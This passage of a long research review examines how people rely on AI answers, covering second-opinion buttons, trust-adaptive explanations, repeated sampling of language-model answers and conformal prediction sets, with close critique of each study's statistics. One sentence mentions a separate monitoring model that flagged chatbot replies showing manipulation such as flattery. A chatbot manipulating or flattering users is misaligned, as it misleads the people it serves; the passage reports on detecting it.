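| How often those people asked when the model was wrong | 50.6% | 43.1% |

Almost two thirds of people never pressed the button for a second opinion. The rest requested one only four to six percentage points more often when the model was wrong than when it was right, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.086). Doubt therefore had little or no influence on when they asked.

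Participants as a whole asked for a second opinion on about 17% of the model's wrong answers. The better peers contradicted only 40% of the wrong answers, so a user with access to them would have received a contradicting opinion on about 7% of the model's errors. The figure is about 12% for the worse peers, who contradicted the model more. Even if every contradicting opinion had led the user to the right answer, second opinions would have left most of the model's errors uncorrected.

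Across all participants, the button did not work as intended. Underreliance was significantly higher in both groups with a button than in the control group. Overreliance seemed to fall, but not significantly, and accuracy hardly changed.

### The 31 people who asked

Lu and colleagues found a more hopeful result when they looked only at people who had asked at least once. These people differed from other participants, for example in having less education and knowing less about programming, so they couldn't fairly be compared with the whole control group. The researchers therefore matched each of them with a similar person in the control group.

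They used each person's age, gender, education, programming knowledge, score on a short reasoning test and other details to estimate how likely that person was to belong to the group with the button. This estimate is called a propensity score. They matched each of the 31 people who had asked the better peers with the control participant whose score was closest, and could use the same control participant more than once. After matching, the two groups had similar backgrounds on average.

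The 31 people accepted 47% of the model's wrong answers, while their matches accepted 61%. This difference was significant, and underreliance was not significantly higher among the 31. The published averages imply that both groups rejected about a fifth of the right answers. If requests caused this result, they had the effect hoped for in the 2021 proposal.

However, matching can only balance what the researchers measured, and they did not measure how careful or suspicious people were during the task. People who request another opinion may also read more of the review, and would then catch more errors even without the opinion. The ideal comparison group would be the control participants who would have requested an opinion if they could, but nobody knows who they were.

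The drop also seems too large for the second opinions alone to explain. The 31 people saw five wrong answers each, 155 in total, and accepted about 22 fewer than their matches did. They asked for an opinion on about half of these answers, and the peers contradicted the model on 40% of wrong answers, so only about 30 of the 155 decisions involved a contradicting opinion. If those opinions had the same effect as in the first experiment, they would have prevented seven or eight acceptances. Opinions that agreed with the model might have prevented about four more, since they had also lowered acceptance a little in that experiment. That leaves nearly half of the drop unexplained, though people may take more notice of an opinion they chose to ask for.

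The statistics are also weaker than they look. The reported spread of the data suggests that the analysis treated 155 yes-or-no decisions as separate data points instead of using an average for each of the 31 people. If so, the result seems more certain than it is, because one person's five decisions are not independent. A trusting person, for example, will tend to accept all five answers. The comparison was also exploratory, and the researchers made it after the main analysis had shown no improvement. In the same comparison for the 44 people who had asked the worse peers, they accepted fewer wrong answers than their matches but also rejected significantly more right ones. Even the successful group made the correct decision only 73% of the time, against 69% for their matches, and would have reached 75% by always agreeing with the model.

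The source of the extra underreliance is also unclear. If the 31 people who asked rejected no more right answers than similar people without a button, the increase in their group must have come mainly from the 60 or so who never asked. Those people saw exactly what the control group saw, apart from an unused button. Perhaps seeing the button made them think the model needed checking, or perhaps the groups differed by chance. The matched control participants could also have been unusually sceptical, but this is less likely because Lu and colleagues report similar results without matching. If the button was the reason, offering a second opinion can make people reject right answers even when they don't ask for one.

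### Why people do not ask

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that accepting an AI system's answer without checking is often a strategic choice and not an unavoidable flaw in how people think. People weigh the effort of checking against what they expect to gain from it, though not necessarily consciously. A simplified version of the argument fits in one line. Suppose a user thinks that the answer is wrong with probability d, that a check would expose the error with probability r, and that avoiding the error is worth v. Checking pays if

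d × r × v > c,

where c is the cost of the check in time and effort.

With the film reviews, checking the model's answer could take more effort than it was worth. Participants could earn five cents for each right answer, provided that they got more than 65% right overall. Reading a whole review takes about a minute, which is worth ten cents to someone who values their time at $6 an hour. For that person, reading the review was not worth it even if they were certain that the model was wrong. Requesting a second opinion took only a click, but the reply was a single word from a stranger. It would often repeat the model's answer, and when it didn't, the participant still had to read the review to find out who was right.

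The same calculation fits the findings that most people opened Warren and colleagues' short extracts, while most people never clicked Kim and colleagues' source links.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five experiments with 731 people, who had to say which of four exits a maze led to. An AI system suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. In some conditions it also highlighted its path through the maze, and when it was wrong the path went through a wall. Highlighting the path reduced overreliance in mazes of 50 by 50 squares, which take a lot of work to solve alone, but made no detectable difference in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25 squares. In other experiments in the series, explanations reduced overreliance more when they were easier to check, for instance when people saw a highlighted path instead of a written list of turns. People also accepted fewer of the AI's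 wrong answers when a correct answer earned them more money.

These results support the idea that people respond to effort and rewards, but they are weaker evidence about requests, because nobody in the main maze experiment had to ask for the path. Participants had also practised with the AI system and learned after each attempt whether it was right, so they knew it made mistakes. And a path through a wall always shows that the AI system is wrong, which a passage about Saint Anthony's life does not do for a wrong answer about patron saints.

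If the account is right, designers can encourage requests by making the reply quicker to read and more likely to settle the question. A second opinion that quoted the sentence it relied on would be better in both respects than a bare "negative". But requests also depend on the user's own doubt, d, which an easier check does not raise. This fits Kim and colleagues' finding that people who accepted a wrong answer were less inclined to follow up.

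### Letting the system decide when to help

An alternative design gives users extra information without being asked, when they seem likely to misjudge the answer. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, based the timing on how much the user trusted the system. Users with little trust got an explanation supporting the system's answer, while those with a lot of trust got one giving reasons it might be wrong.

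Each participant worked through 30 problems. Laypeople answered school science questions with two options, and doctors diagnosed patients from a list of symptoms. For each problem, people answered alone, saw the AI system's answer and its confidence, gave a final answer and learned which answer was right. They then rated their trust in the system from 0 to 10. The system added a supporting explanation when the latest rating was 4 or lower and an opposing one when it was 9 or 10. The opposing explanations gave a reason to doubt the system's answer, such as another disease that would fit the symptoms, but did not change that answer.

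A preliminary study showed why trust might be a useful signal. Srinivasan and Thomason counted only cases where the person's first answer differed from the system's. Doctors switched to 26% of the system's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise.

Supporting explanations shown when trust was low cut underreliance by 13% to 31%, depending on the task and on how well the system's confidence matched its accuracy. Opposing explanations shown when trust was high cut overreliance by 10% to 23%. Showing explanations every time generally worked less well, and constant supporting explanations made the doctors' decisions less accurate.

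Most of these tests used a simulated AI system, but one used a real language model, Llama 3.1 8B, on the science questions. The model answered each question ten times, gave its most common answer, and reported the share of the ten answers that matched it as its confidence. When people's trust was low, they rejected 65.1% of the model's right answers without the extra explanations and 44.4% with them. When their trust was high, they accepted 56.4% of its wrong answers without the explanations and 42.4% with them. Across both low and high trust, the share of correct final decisions rose from 58.4% without the explanations to 67.8% with them.

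These improvements are larger than any that Lu and colleagues found with a button, and the opposing explanations reached the trusting users who are least likely to press one. But each condition had only 20 to 30 people. Although people were randomly assigned to groups, an explanation can change how much they trust the system afterwards, so those who reported low trust in one group may have differed from those who reported it in the other. People also had to wait 15 seconds before answering when a supporting explanation appeared, so some of its effect may have come from the delay. In a separate test, a forced ten-second pause with no explanation reduced overreliance when trust was high.

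The bigger obstacle is that the system needs a measure of how much the user trusts it. Participants reported their trust after every problem, which few people would put up with in ordinary use. Srinivasan and Thomason tried five ways of estimating trust from the course of the interaction, such as how often the system had been right lately. The best estimate correlated with reported trust at only 0.51. None of the methods scored above 0.5 at detecting moments of low or high trust, on a scale where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. Most of them also required information about whether the system's earlier answers were right, which a chatbot that answers factual questions usually doesn't have.

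A system could instead base the timing on the answer itself. Lu and colleagues suggest showing a second opinion when the model's confidence is low, which would need no information about the user but would miss the model's confident errors. The warnings in *AI Watchdog* came from a separate model that read the chatbot's replies, and they worked on people who had not asked for help. That model looked for signs of manipulation, such as flattery, which it could recognise from a reply's wording. A monitor for factual errors would have to look the answer up, because a wrong date for the founding of Milan reads just like the right one.

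## Several generated answers to one question

A system can also answer the same question again so that users can compare its answers. The 2021 system ranked candidate answers that it had found in Wikipedia, so it already had a list of alternatives. A language model writes a single answer and has no such list, but it may answer differently when asked again. *One vs. Many* (Lee, Son and colleagues, 2024) mentions that ChatGPT sometimes named Japan and sometimes Hong Kong as the country with the highest life expectancy.

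### From samples to candidates

A language model writes text one piece at a time, each a word or part of a word. It calculates a probability for every possible next piece, and the system normally draws one at random according to those probabilities. If "Japan" has a probability of 60% and "Hong" 30%, repeated runs will produce both. Later probabilities depend on the pieces already drawn, so one early draw can change a whole passage. The temperature, which the 2021 study used to correct confidence figures, controls how random the draws are. At a temperature near zero, the system almost always picks the most probable piece.

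A system can turn this randomness into a list of candidates in four steps:

1. Generate several answers to the same question.
2. Group the answers that mean the same.
3. Count the answers in each group.
4. Show one answer from each group, starting with the largest.

The second step is the hardest, because differently worded answers can mean the same thing. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) describes a method that puts two answers in the same group only if another model judges that each implies the other. The method would group "Spanish" with "from Spain" but not with "European", because a European need not be Spanish.

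Suppose a system prompts a model ten times for the date Milan was founded. Six answers give 1899, three give a date around 600 BC, and one gives 1908. Grouping the answers by date leaves the user with three candidates to look at instead of ten texts.

The counts estimate how often the model would give each answer if asked again, so 60% for 1899 is not its chance of being right. With ten samples the estimate is rough, and the long-run share of 1899 could plausibly be from about 30% to 85%. The shares also depend on the temperature. If each answer were a single piece of text, halving the temperature would turn shares of 60%, 30% and 10% into 78%, 20% and 2%, though the facts would be the same. In this example, the split also reflects ambiguity about whether "Milan" means the football club or the city.

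A model can also repeat a popular mistake. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested semantic entropy, which applies the entropy formula from the fact-checking experiment to the shares of the groups. It is 0.90 for the Milan example and 0 when all the answers agree. On questions about common misconceptions, wrong answers had higher semantic entropy than right ones only slightly more often than chance (a score of 58%, compared with 50% for guessing).

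Developers can find out how reliable a count of matching answers is by checking how often groups of that size are right on questions with known answers. Candidate lists with a statistical guarantee use a similar check. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, generated 20 answers per question with OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. After correction against known answers, the model's written confidence estimates were a better guide to correctness than the agreement among its 20 answers.

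Users may still read the counts as probabilities. *RELIC* (Cheng, Sachan and colleagues, 2023) presents an interface that splits a long answer into claims and marks how many other samples support each one. Clicking a marked word opens a list of alternatives, with a bar showing how many samples support each. One participant looked up the designer Don Featherstone. More than half of the samples gave his birth year as 1936, and the others gave years from 1920 to 1933. The participant settled on 1936 because most samples agreed.

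Without such an interface, people compare few answers. Cheng and colleagues first watched five regular users of language models check facts by generating answers repeatedly. None generated more than five answers per question, and one said they would look at only three even if they had ten.

### One, two or three passages

Lee and colleagues studied what happens when people read several generated answers in full. They first put 20 questions to ChatGPT in September 2023 and compared 60 pairs of replies. Some pairs came from asking the same question twice, some from rewording it, and some from asking ChatGPT whether its answer was correct. The replies differed in five ways:

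- **Main answer:** the two replies answered the question differently, and their supporting details differed too.
- **Amount of detail:** the answer was the same, but one reply gave more supporting details.
- **Content of detail:** the answer and the number of details were the same, but the details were different.
- **Expansion of detail:** the details were the same, but one reply said more about some of them.
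- **Paraphrase:** only the wording differed. This was the most common kind.

In the main experiment, 252 people read about which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. The answer was taken to be the United Kingdom, which only about a fifth of a pilot group had known or guessed. The researchers had ChatGPT generate one passage with that answer and another naming Germany. They then edited the two to differ only in the country and its related details, and made paraphrases of both.

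Participants first gave their own answer, then read one, two or three passages. The researchers used every possible order of right and wrong passages, which made 14 versions with 18 people each. Afterwards people answered three comprehension questions and rated the AI system's ability from 1 to 7. Regressions gave these estimates of the effect of disagreement between passages, in standard deviations:

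| | Perceived ability of the AI | Comprehension |
|---|---|---|
| All participants | −0.16 | +0.13 |
| Two passages compared with one | −0.18 | +0.11 |
| Three passages compared with one | −0.13 | no significant effect |

The fall in perceived ability is the better supported result, because it also appears in the unadjusted averages. Average comprehension was similar whether or not the passages disagreed, and the benefit appeared only after statistical adjustment. Lee and colleagues adjusted for the share of correct passages, among other things. But that share already determines whether the passages disagree, since they agree only when all are correct or all are wrong. If the regression has a separate term for each share, as the published list of variables suggests, it cannot separate the effect of disagreement from the effect of the share.

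The comprehension score rose with the share of correct passages, so it too seems to be a mixture, reflecting both whether people understood the text and whether they ended up with the true answer. Disagreement between passages raised the score most on the question about the country (+0.24), less on one about a detail that differed between the passages (+0.15), and not significantly on one about a detail they all shared. Some participants said the disagreement had made them stop and read more carefully, which would explain the first two results but not the third.

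By resampling their data, Lee and colleagues also estimated what would happen with models that were right 50% to 98% of the time. Two passages improved comprehension at every level, and more so for more accurate models. Disagreement can hardly be the main reason. If p is the model's accuracy and the passages are independent, two of them disagree in

2p(1 − p)

of cases, which is 50% when p is 0.5 but only 4% when p is 0.98. With an accurate model, nearly everyone reads two right passages, so the benefit probably comes from meeting the same correct information twice, if it isn't chance.

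Three passages lowered comprehension at almost every level of model accuracy, and Lee and colleagues give two reasons. The first is that most people with three conflicting passages went along with the majority and ignored the right passage if it was outnumbered. One participant was confident because "Germany came out twice out of the three passages". Two conflicting passages have no majority, so the reader has to weigh them. But following the majority works well when most passages are right. If each is independently right 80% of the time, the majority of three is right in 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6% of cases. So three passages should have helped with accurate models, and they didn't. The second reason is that three passages of up to 180 words were a lot to read, and people may have skimmed them.

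Grouping similar answers would leave readers with less to read. Lee and colleagues suggest showing one passage for each of the two most common answers, along with the share of samples that gave that answer. However, readers would see from the shares which answer was in the majority.

The experiment was mainly about comprehension, but Lee and colleagues also counted how many people dropped their first answer for the AI system's:

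| | All passages agreed | Three passages split two to one |
|---|---|---|
| Person wrong, AI's (majority) answer right: switched to it | 36 of 38 (95%) | 27 of 38 (71%) |
| Person right, AI's (majority) answer wrong: switched to it | 18 of 19 (95%) | 11 of 16 (69%) |

Disagreement reduced good and bad switches about equally, much as second opinions made people reject both right and wrong verdicts on film reviews. The numbers are small, and they exclude people who read two conflicting passages, because the system had no majority answer for them to switch to. So there is no measure of reliance for the arrangement that Lee and colleagues recommend when a model is right less than about 90% of the time.

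These findings come from a single question and passages edited to differ far more neatly than real samples would. The instructions also explained why there were several passages, and participants got them all without asking, whereas a user who has to ask for a second answer may never see that the answers conflict.

### Choosing between two answers

Reading two answers helps only if people can tell which is better. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) had 21 crowd workers compare pairs of answers to 30 questions, such as how Ponzi schemes differ from similar schemes. In each pair, one answer drew on relevant passages that covered the question well, while the other covered only one aspect or came from the model's memory, without sources. Workers rated on a five-point scale which answer they trusted more, then did so again after seeing the same pair with explanations.

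Participants favoured the reliable answer in 84 of 300 comparisons without explanations (28%) and in 165 with them (55%). The scale also let them trust both answers equally, so the 28% does not mean that they did worse than guessing. In 69 cases, the explanations led a participant to switch from the weaker answer to the better one. Links from individual statements to sources did this 27 times, a list of supporting passages 23 times, and a note on what the answer covered or left out 19 times.

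However, the explanations largely revealed which answer was better. Workers read that the weaker answer had "no traceable origin", or that it might miss important points. The researchers could point out these flaws because they had created them. A real system can detect whether it retrieved any sources, but what its answer omits is harder to detect. Even with this help, workers failed to favour the better answer 45% of the time. Some preferred the weaker one, which was not necessarily false, because it was clearer or gave more practical advice. Six of the 21 workers supplied 180 of the 300 comparisons, so the result depends heavily on a few people.

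Xu and colleagues chose 122 questions with definite answers on which GPT-5 mini was unsure, and showed people the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. The model produced the pair directly, rather than by sampling many answers and counting how often each appeared. People's majority vote on each question was right 28.4% of the time without help and 38.3% of the time with the two answers. The model alone was right 37.7% of the time, less than one question behind the majority vote with its help.

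Most of the improvement came from questions the model got right, where people's accuracy rose by 17.4 points. On questions the model got wrong, their accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which could be chance. People tended to stick to the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was right. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, too, people did worse on the main question if the wrong passage came first. An answer that users see only after asking for it always comes second, so they may discount it as well.

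### Quiz players with two AI teammates

People who know the subject can do much better. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran two quiz tournaments in which 23 experienced players formed nine teams. Each team picked two AI teammates from a pool of 16 systems. For the questions studied here, the players agreed on a first answer, saw each AI teammate's answer, confidence score and explanation, and then gave a final answer.

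The players' first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%. An AI answer picked at random would have been right 59.4% of the time, and at least one of the two AI answers was right 77.6% of the time. So the players usually recognised a right answer when they saw one.

In one question, players had to name the element halfway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. They correctly answered nitrogen. One AI teammate made an arithmetic mistake and answered carbon with 93% confidence, while the other answered nitrogen with 87% confidence and explained it clearly. The players kept nitrogen, but would have switched to carbon if they had gone by confidence. In general, when the players and the AI systems disagreed, choosing the answer with the highest confidence worked little better than chance.

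Players abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when the explanations cited specific clues from the question. Gor and colleagues also compared 57 features of the explanations. Players tended to choose explanations that contained quotation marks or shared many words with the question, but these features were weak predictors of whether the answer was right. Only one feature, how well the explanation used the clues as evidence, was among the strongest predictors of both correctness and the players' choices.

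Agreement between the AI teammates also led to good switches. Players switched to the right answer 82% of the time when both teammates gave it, compared with 45% when only one did. The most harmful case was when one teammate repeated the players' own mistake and the other had the right answer. Players then kept their wrong answer in 20 of 31 cases (65%), compared with 3.9% of all cases in which they were wrong and help was available. A list of candidate answers can therefore do harm if it includes the user's own mistaken guess.

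The explanations and the agreement were not randomly assigned, so easier questions may have produced both clearer explanations and more agreement. Unlike most users, the players could also discuss the answers with each other and watch how each AI teammate performed. When the AI teammates disagreed, players picked the right one 27% of the time early on and 75% later. The two AI teammates were built separately, so their agreement is better evidence than agreement between two samples from one model.

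### When every sample is wrong

Repeated sampling can reveal a mistake only if the model sometimes answers differently. If the right answer makes up a share s of the model's answers, the chance that it appears at least once in n samples is

1 − (1 − s)ⁿ.

For s = 5%, that is 40% with ten samples and 92% with 50. If s is zero, no number of samples will help.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied questions on which a model gave the same wrong answer 16 times, once with randomness turned off and 15 times with it on. Semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's answers differ in meaning, ranked wrong answers that varied as more doubtful than right answers 82% to 92% of the time, depending on the model and the questions. It did the same for wrong answers that never varied only 36% to 54% of the time, which is about as good as guessing or worse.

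*Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) suggests that a consistently wrong model might still give its own words a low probability, which a system could use as a warning. But in Tan and colleagues' tests, checks based on those probabilities scored only 46% to 63%.

Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many or slightly more that stayed the same. Tan and colleagues tested models from 2024 at a fairly low temperature, and more randomness would have made some of the constant errors vary. But if the pattern holds for newer models, repeated sampling will expose a shrinking share of their errors.

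If a user asks for other answers and the model gives the same one again, the repetition can look like confirmation, as it did to some of Kim and colleagues' participants. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, nearly all participants who started with the right answer abandoned it when every passage they read was wrong.

When one model keeps giving the same wrong answer, a second model may give a different one. Qwen2.5-14B and Llama3.1-70B are open models from different companies. Of the questions on which Qwen always gave the same wrong answer, Llama consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6%. On the rest, a list drawn from both models would usually have included at least one other answer, though not necessarily the right one. The second model should be about as accurate as the first, for the same reason as with second opinions.

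## Candidate lists with a coverage guarantee

In the experiments on several generated answers, researchers fixed the number of answers in advance, but no single number suits every question. A second answer is a distraction when the first is almost certainly right, and a list of two will often omit the right answer when five are plausible. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the late 1990s, lets the length vary. It produces a prediction set, a list of candidates that contains the right answer at a rate the developer chooses, such as 90%. This rate is called coverage.

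### How the method sets the length

The simplest version, split conformal prediction, needs a model that gives every candidate a probability. It also needs some calibration questions, whose answers the developer knows and the model did not train on. It has four steps:

1. Choose an acceptable error rate, α. For 90% coverage, α is 0.1.
2. For each of the n calibration questions, score the right answer as 1 minus the model's probability for it.
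3. Sort these scores from lowest to highest and take number ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as the cut-off, where the brackets mean rounding up.
4. For a new question, score every candidate in the same way and show all those that score no higher than the cut-off.

The guarantee is then

probability that the list contains the right answer ≥ 1 − α.

With 99 calibration questions and α = 0.1, the cut-off is the 90th smallest score, because 100 × 0.9 = 90. If that score is 0.85, the system shows every candidate with a probability of at least 0.15. Suppose a user asks when Milan was founded, and the model gives 1899 a probability of 0.55, 600 BC 0.25, 1908 0.12 and some other date 0.08. The user sees 1899 and 600 BC. For an easier question with probabilities of 0.93, 0.04, 0.02 and 0.01, the user sees one candidate.

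The guarantee assumes that the calibration questions and the new question are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The score of the new question's right answer is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in a ranking with the 99 calibration scores. The right answer makes the list if its score ranks in the first 90, which happens 90% of the time.

The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate. If a model often gives right answers a low probability, the cut-off rises and the lists get longer, but the coverage stays the same. Temperature scaling, the correction used in the 2021 study, can therefore change the lists but is not needed for the guarantee. The guarantee does require exchangeability, which fails if, for example, a developer calibrates on trivia and users ask about their health. The 90% is also an average over possible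 sets of calibration questions. With only 99 calibration questions, the true rate for a particular system could easily be 85% or 95%.

### A trial with 450 people

Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, tested whether lists of varying length help people more than lists of fixed length. Each participant did one of three tasks:

- name the object in a photograph that appeared for 0.22 seconds
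- pick the emotion expressed in a comment from the website Reddit
- decide what kind of thing a name in a Wikipedia sentence referred to, such as a politician or a sports team

For each task, 50 people had no help, 50 saw the model's three most likely answers, and 50 saw a conformal list. After 20 practice questions, people answered 50 more, or 100 more in the photograph task. They saw the right answer after each question and earned a bonus for accuracy.

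To make the comparison fair, the researchers measured how often the top three answers to the calibration questions included the right one, then built conformal lists with the same error rate. Their score was more elaborate than 1 minus the probability and favoured short lists, but they set the cut-off in the same way.

| | Photographs | Emotions | Names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options to choose from | 20 | 10 | 20 |
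| Three-item list contained the right answer | 95.0% | 94.4% | 98.3% |
| Conformal list contained the right answer | 94.1% | 91.8% | 98.2% |
| Average length of conformal list | 1.68 | 2.49 | 1.82 |
| Model's first choice was right | 83.3% | 67.2% | 91.1% |

People were more accurate with conformal lists than with three-item lists in all three tasks. In the emotion task, they were right 59.1% of the time with conformal lists and 55.4% with three-item lists. The published effect sizes imply that people without help were right roughly 48% of the time. Effect sizes give the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations, a measure of how much individuals vary.

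| Gain in accuracy (effect size) | Photographs | Emotions | Names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-item list over no help | 0.3 (not significant) | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Conformal list over no help | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Conformal list over three-item list | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

The effect on speed was less consistent. On average, people with conformal lists were fastest with photographs and names, while people without help were fastest with emotions. The differences were significant only for names, where people with conformal lists were much faster than both other groups (an effect size of 0.9).

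Cresswell and colleagues credit the gain in accuracy to conformal lists being shorter for the same coverage and to their length, which shows people how certain the model is. Part of the gain may also come from people learning the model's first choice in the cases where it was most reliable. The researchers did not tell people which candidate the model ranked first, but a conformal list with a single entry revealed it, while a three-item list never did. Conformal lists also helped most when they had a single entry. A group shown both the model's first choice and its confidence would have tested this explanation, but the trial did not include one.

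That omission matters because the model alone did better than people with any kind of help in two of the three tasks. Someone who always took its first choice of emotion would have been right 67.2% of the time, eight percentage points more often than people with conformal lists. People did better than the model only in the photograph task, and they did so even without help.

In a follow-up, another 50 people did the emotion task with longer conformal lists, which averaged 2.77 entries instead of 2.49. They were right 56.9% of the time, about two points less than with the shorter lists. The drop could be chance, but a plausible cause is that fewer lists had a single entry, since people did about as well as before on lists of any given length. A second follow-up replaced the photograph model with a weaker one, whose first choice was right 61.1% of the time. The weaker model produced fewer single-entry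 lists, and conformal lists helped people much less.

### What the guarantee leaves open

Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) question how useful such lists are for decisions. In *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, they argue that it is unclear how a coverage guarantee relates to a person's goals and how they make decisions.

One of their objections is that the guarantee holds on average, not for each question. People in the emotion task read above every list, "There is a 92% probability the answer is one of". But 92% was the rate over all the comments, and the rate for sarcastic ones, for example, could have been far lower. Suppose the lists contain the right answer for 98% of 80 easy questions and 58% of 20 hard ones. They then contain it for 78.4 + 11.6 = 90 of the 100 questions, so a 90% guarantee holds despite the much lower rate on hard questions. Similarly, the model in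 the photograph task was poor at recognising some objects, such as bandages, batteries and buckets, and people with conformal lists tended to do worse on those than people without help.

Developers can only partly fix this. Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, note that a guarantee for each individual case is generally impossible when cases vary continuously. A developer can still calibrate separately for groups chosen beforehand, such as medical and historical questions, and get a guarantee for each group. The blog post *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions* (2024) treats it as a misconception that the method can offer only an average guarantee. But it warns that no method protects against every difference between calibration cases and new ones, so someone has to decide which differences to allow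 for.

The other objection is that the guarantee does not help a person choose from the list. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) illustrates this with two simulated users. One always recognises the right answer if it is on the list, and the other picks from the list at random. With the three-item emotion lists, the first user would be right 94.4% of the time, which is the lists' coverage, and the second would be right a third as often, or 31.5% of the time. The real participants were right 55.4% of the time, which is closer to the random guesser.

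Conformal lists left most of this problem unsolved. The lists contained the right emotion 91.8% of the time, but people chose it only 59.1% of the time, so the right answer was on the list in roughly four fifths or more of their mistakes. People picked an answer from the list 92% of the time, about as often as its stated coverage, but this does not show that they chose answers outside the list when it lacked the right one.

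Lists can also include candidates that an expert would dismiss at once. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared conformal lists for images of cervical cells with the labels several experts gave each image. The lists reliably contained the true class but often included unlikely ones too.

### The case for prediction sets

A month before this critique appeared, Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025) proposed a rule for acting on a list in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*. For each possible action, the user finds the worst result it could have if any candidate on the list were true, then takes the action whose worst result is least bad. They prove that, given only the coverage guarantee, this is the best policy for cautious people who want a result they can count on with a chosen probability, such as 90%. They also prove that a well-designed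 prediction set contains all the information such a person needs.

Suppose a doctor has a list of two possible diseases. Treating the patient at home would cost at most 2 units of harm if either disease is the true one, and sending the patient to hospital would cost 5 whatever the disease. The rule favours treatment at home. But it ignores diseases that are not on the list, and one of those might make treatment at home cost 100. Wang and Dobriban therefore add a penalty for what the list may have missed:

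worst-case average loss = L_in + α × max(L_out − L_in, 0),

where L_in is the action's worst loss if the truth is on the list and L_out its worst loss if it is not. With α = 0.1, treatment at home scores 2 + 0.1 × 98 = 11.8 and hospital still scores 5, so the doctor should choose hospital.

These rules answer the objection better for treatments than for facts. If a list offers 1899 and 600 BC as founding dates, believing either one is a mistake if the other is true, so the worst case is the same for both. The rule becomes useful once the user has another option, such as looking the date up. If being wrong would be worse than the effort of looking it up, a cautious user should accept the answer when the list has one entry and look it up when the list has more, so the list is mainly useful for deciding when to check.

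Kiyani and colleagues also limit their claim to cautious decision-makers. They describe calibrated probabilities as the right form of information for people who want the best result on average. Someone who asks an assistant everyday questions is probably in this second group, so candidates with calibrated confidence figures would serve them better than a bare list.

Hullman replied to Ben Recht's critique of conformal prediction. In a follow-up blog post, *conformal prediction and people* (2024), Hullman argued that the method, like any measure of uncertainty, is incomplete but can still be useful, and that researchers should test how people use prediction sets compared with the alternatives. The trial by Cresswell and colleagues is the best evidence of this kind in favour of conformal lists, but it compared them with a list that showed no ranking or confidence.

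### When the model has to write the candidates

In the trial, the model chose from 10 or 20 fixed options, so the right answer always had a score. A question such as when Milan was founded has no fixed options, so the system must first generate candidates, for instance by sampling. If none of them is right, no cut-off can put the right answer on the list.

Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees*, build this limit into the method. Their system samples 20 answers to each question. It gives each answer a reliability score based on the probabilities of its words, its similarity to the other samples and the number of samples that share its meaning. The list contains every answer above a cut-off. To set the cut-off, they count the calibration questions for which the list would contain no right answer, and choose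 the strictest cut-off for which

(number of failures + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

With 1,000 calibration questions and α = 0.1, the lists can fail on up to 99 of them. If all 20 samples are wrong for 150 of the questions, even a list of all 20 will fail 150 times, so the developer can promise at most about 85% coverage, not 90%. More samples raise this maximum, but each additional sample helps less.

Li and colleagues tested the method with five open models on six question sets, including medical and financial ones. The lists generally met or came close to coverage targets below the ceiling and fell short of those above it. Changing how the system scored answers affected list length much more than coverage. Merging near-identical answers shortened the lists further.

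However, a program decided which answers counted as right, usually by checking whether they were similar enough in meaning to a reference answer. A sentence with the wrong date can be very similar to one with the right date, so the guarantee is only as reliable as this check.

The ceiling can be very low. In *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation*, Azizi (2026) generated 50 answers per question and aimed for 90% coverage. With Qwen3-8B, a small open model, the lists contained the right answer to 81% of questions in TriviaQA, a standard trivia collection, but only 37% in SimpleQA, a collection of harder factual questions. Both figures are ceilings, because the lists included the right answer whenever the model had produced it. The SimpleQA lists had fewer than two entries on average, so users could not tell from their length that the right answer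 was usually missing. The larger Qwen3-32B produced the right answer to about the same share of SimpleQA questions. The best current models can answer more questions than either, which would raise the ceiling, but developers would still have to measure it. Azizi warns that presenting such lists as if they met the target may lead users to trust them too readily.

A system could instead admit that the right answer may be missing. Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen*, add an entry for "everything else" when the sampled answers are not enough to reach the target. To decide when to add it, they estimate how likely the next sample is to be an answer that has not come up yet:

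chance of a new answer ≈ number of answers seen exactly once / number of samples.

Among the ten sampled dates for Milan in the previous section, only 1908 came up exactly once, so the estimate is 1/10. The system uses a related estimate to decide when another sample would add too little to be worth generating. On school mathematics problems with a target of 95%, 16% of the lists included "everything else", compared with 61% and 70% for two earlier methods that used about as many samples.

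An "everything else" entry makes any coverage target reachable, because a list that includes it can never be wrong. The entry is useful only if it appears mainly when the right answer is missing. The estimate is poorly suited to this, because a model that repeats one wrong answer 50 times produces nothing new and gets an estimate of zero. When Azizi used the estimate to flag questions whose right answer the model had not produced, it did only slightly better than chance (a score of 0.55, where 0.5 is guessing). When tuned to reach 90% coverage, it put a warning on 88% of the questions, so users would soon have learned to ignore it. Azizi's own detector, which learned from questions with known answers, scored 0.78 and put a warning on 46%. The right answer was missing in 57% of the cases it flagged.

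### Lists on request

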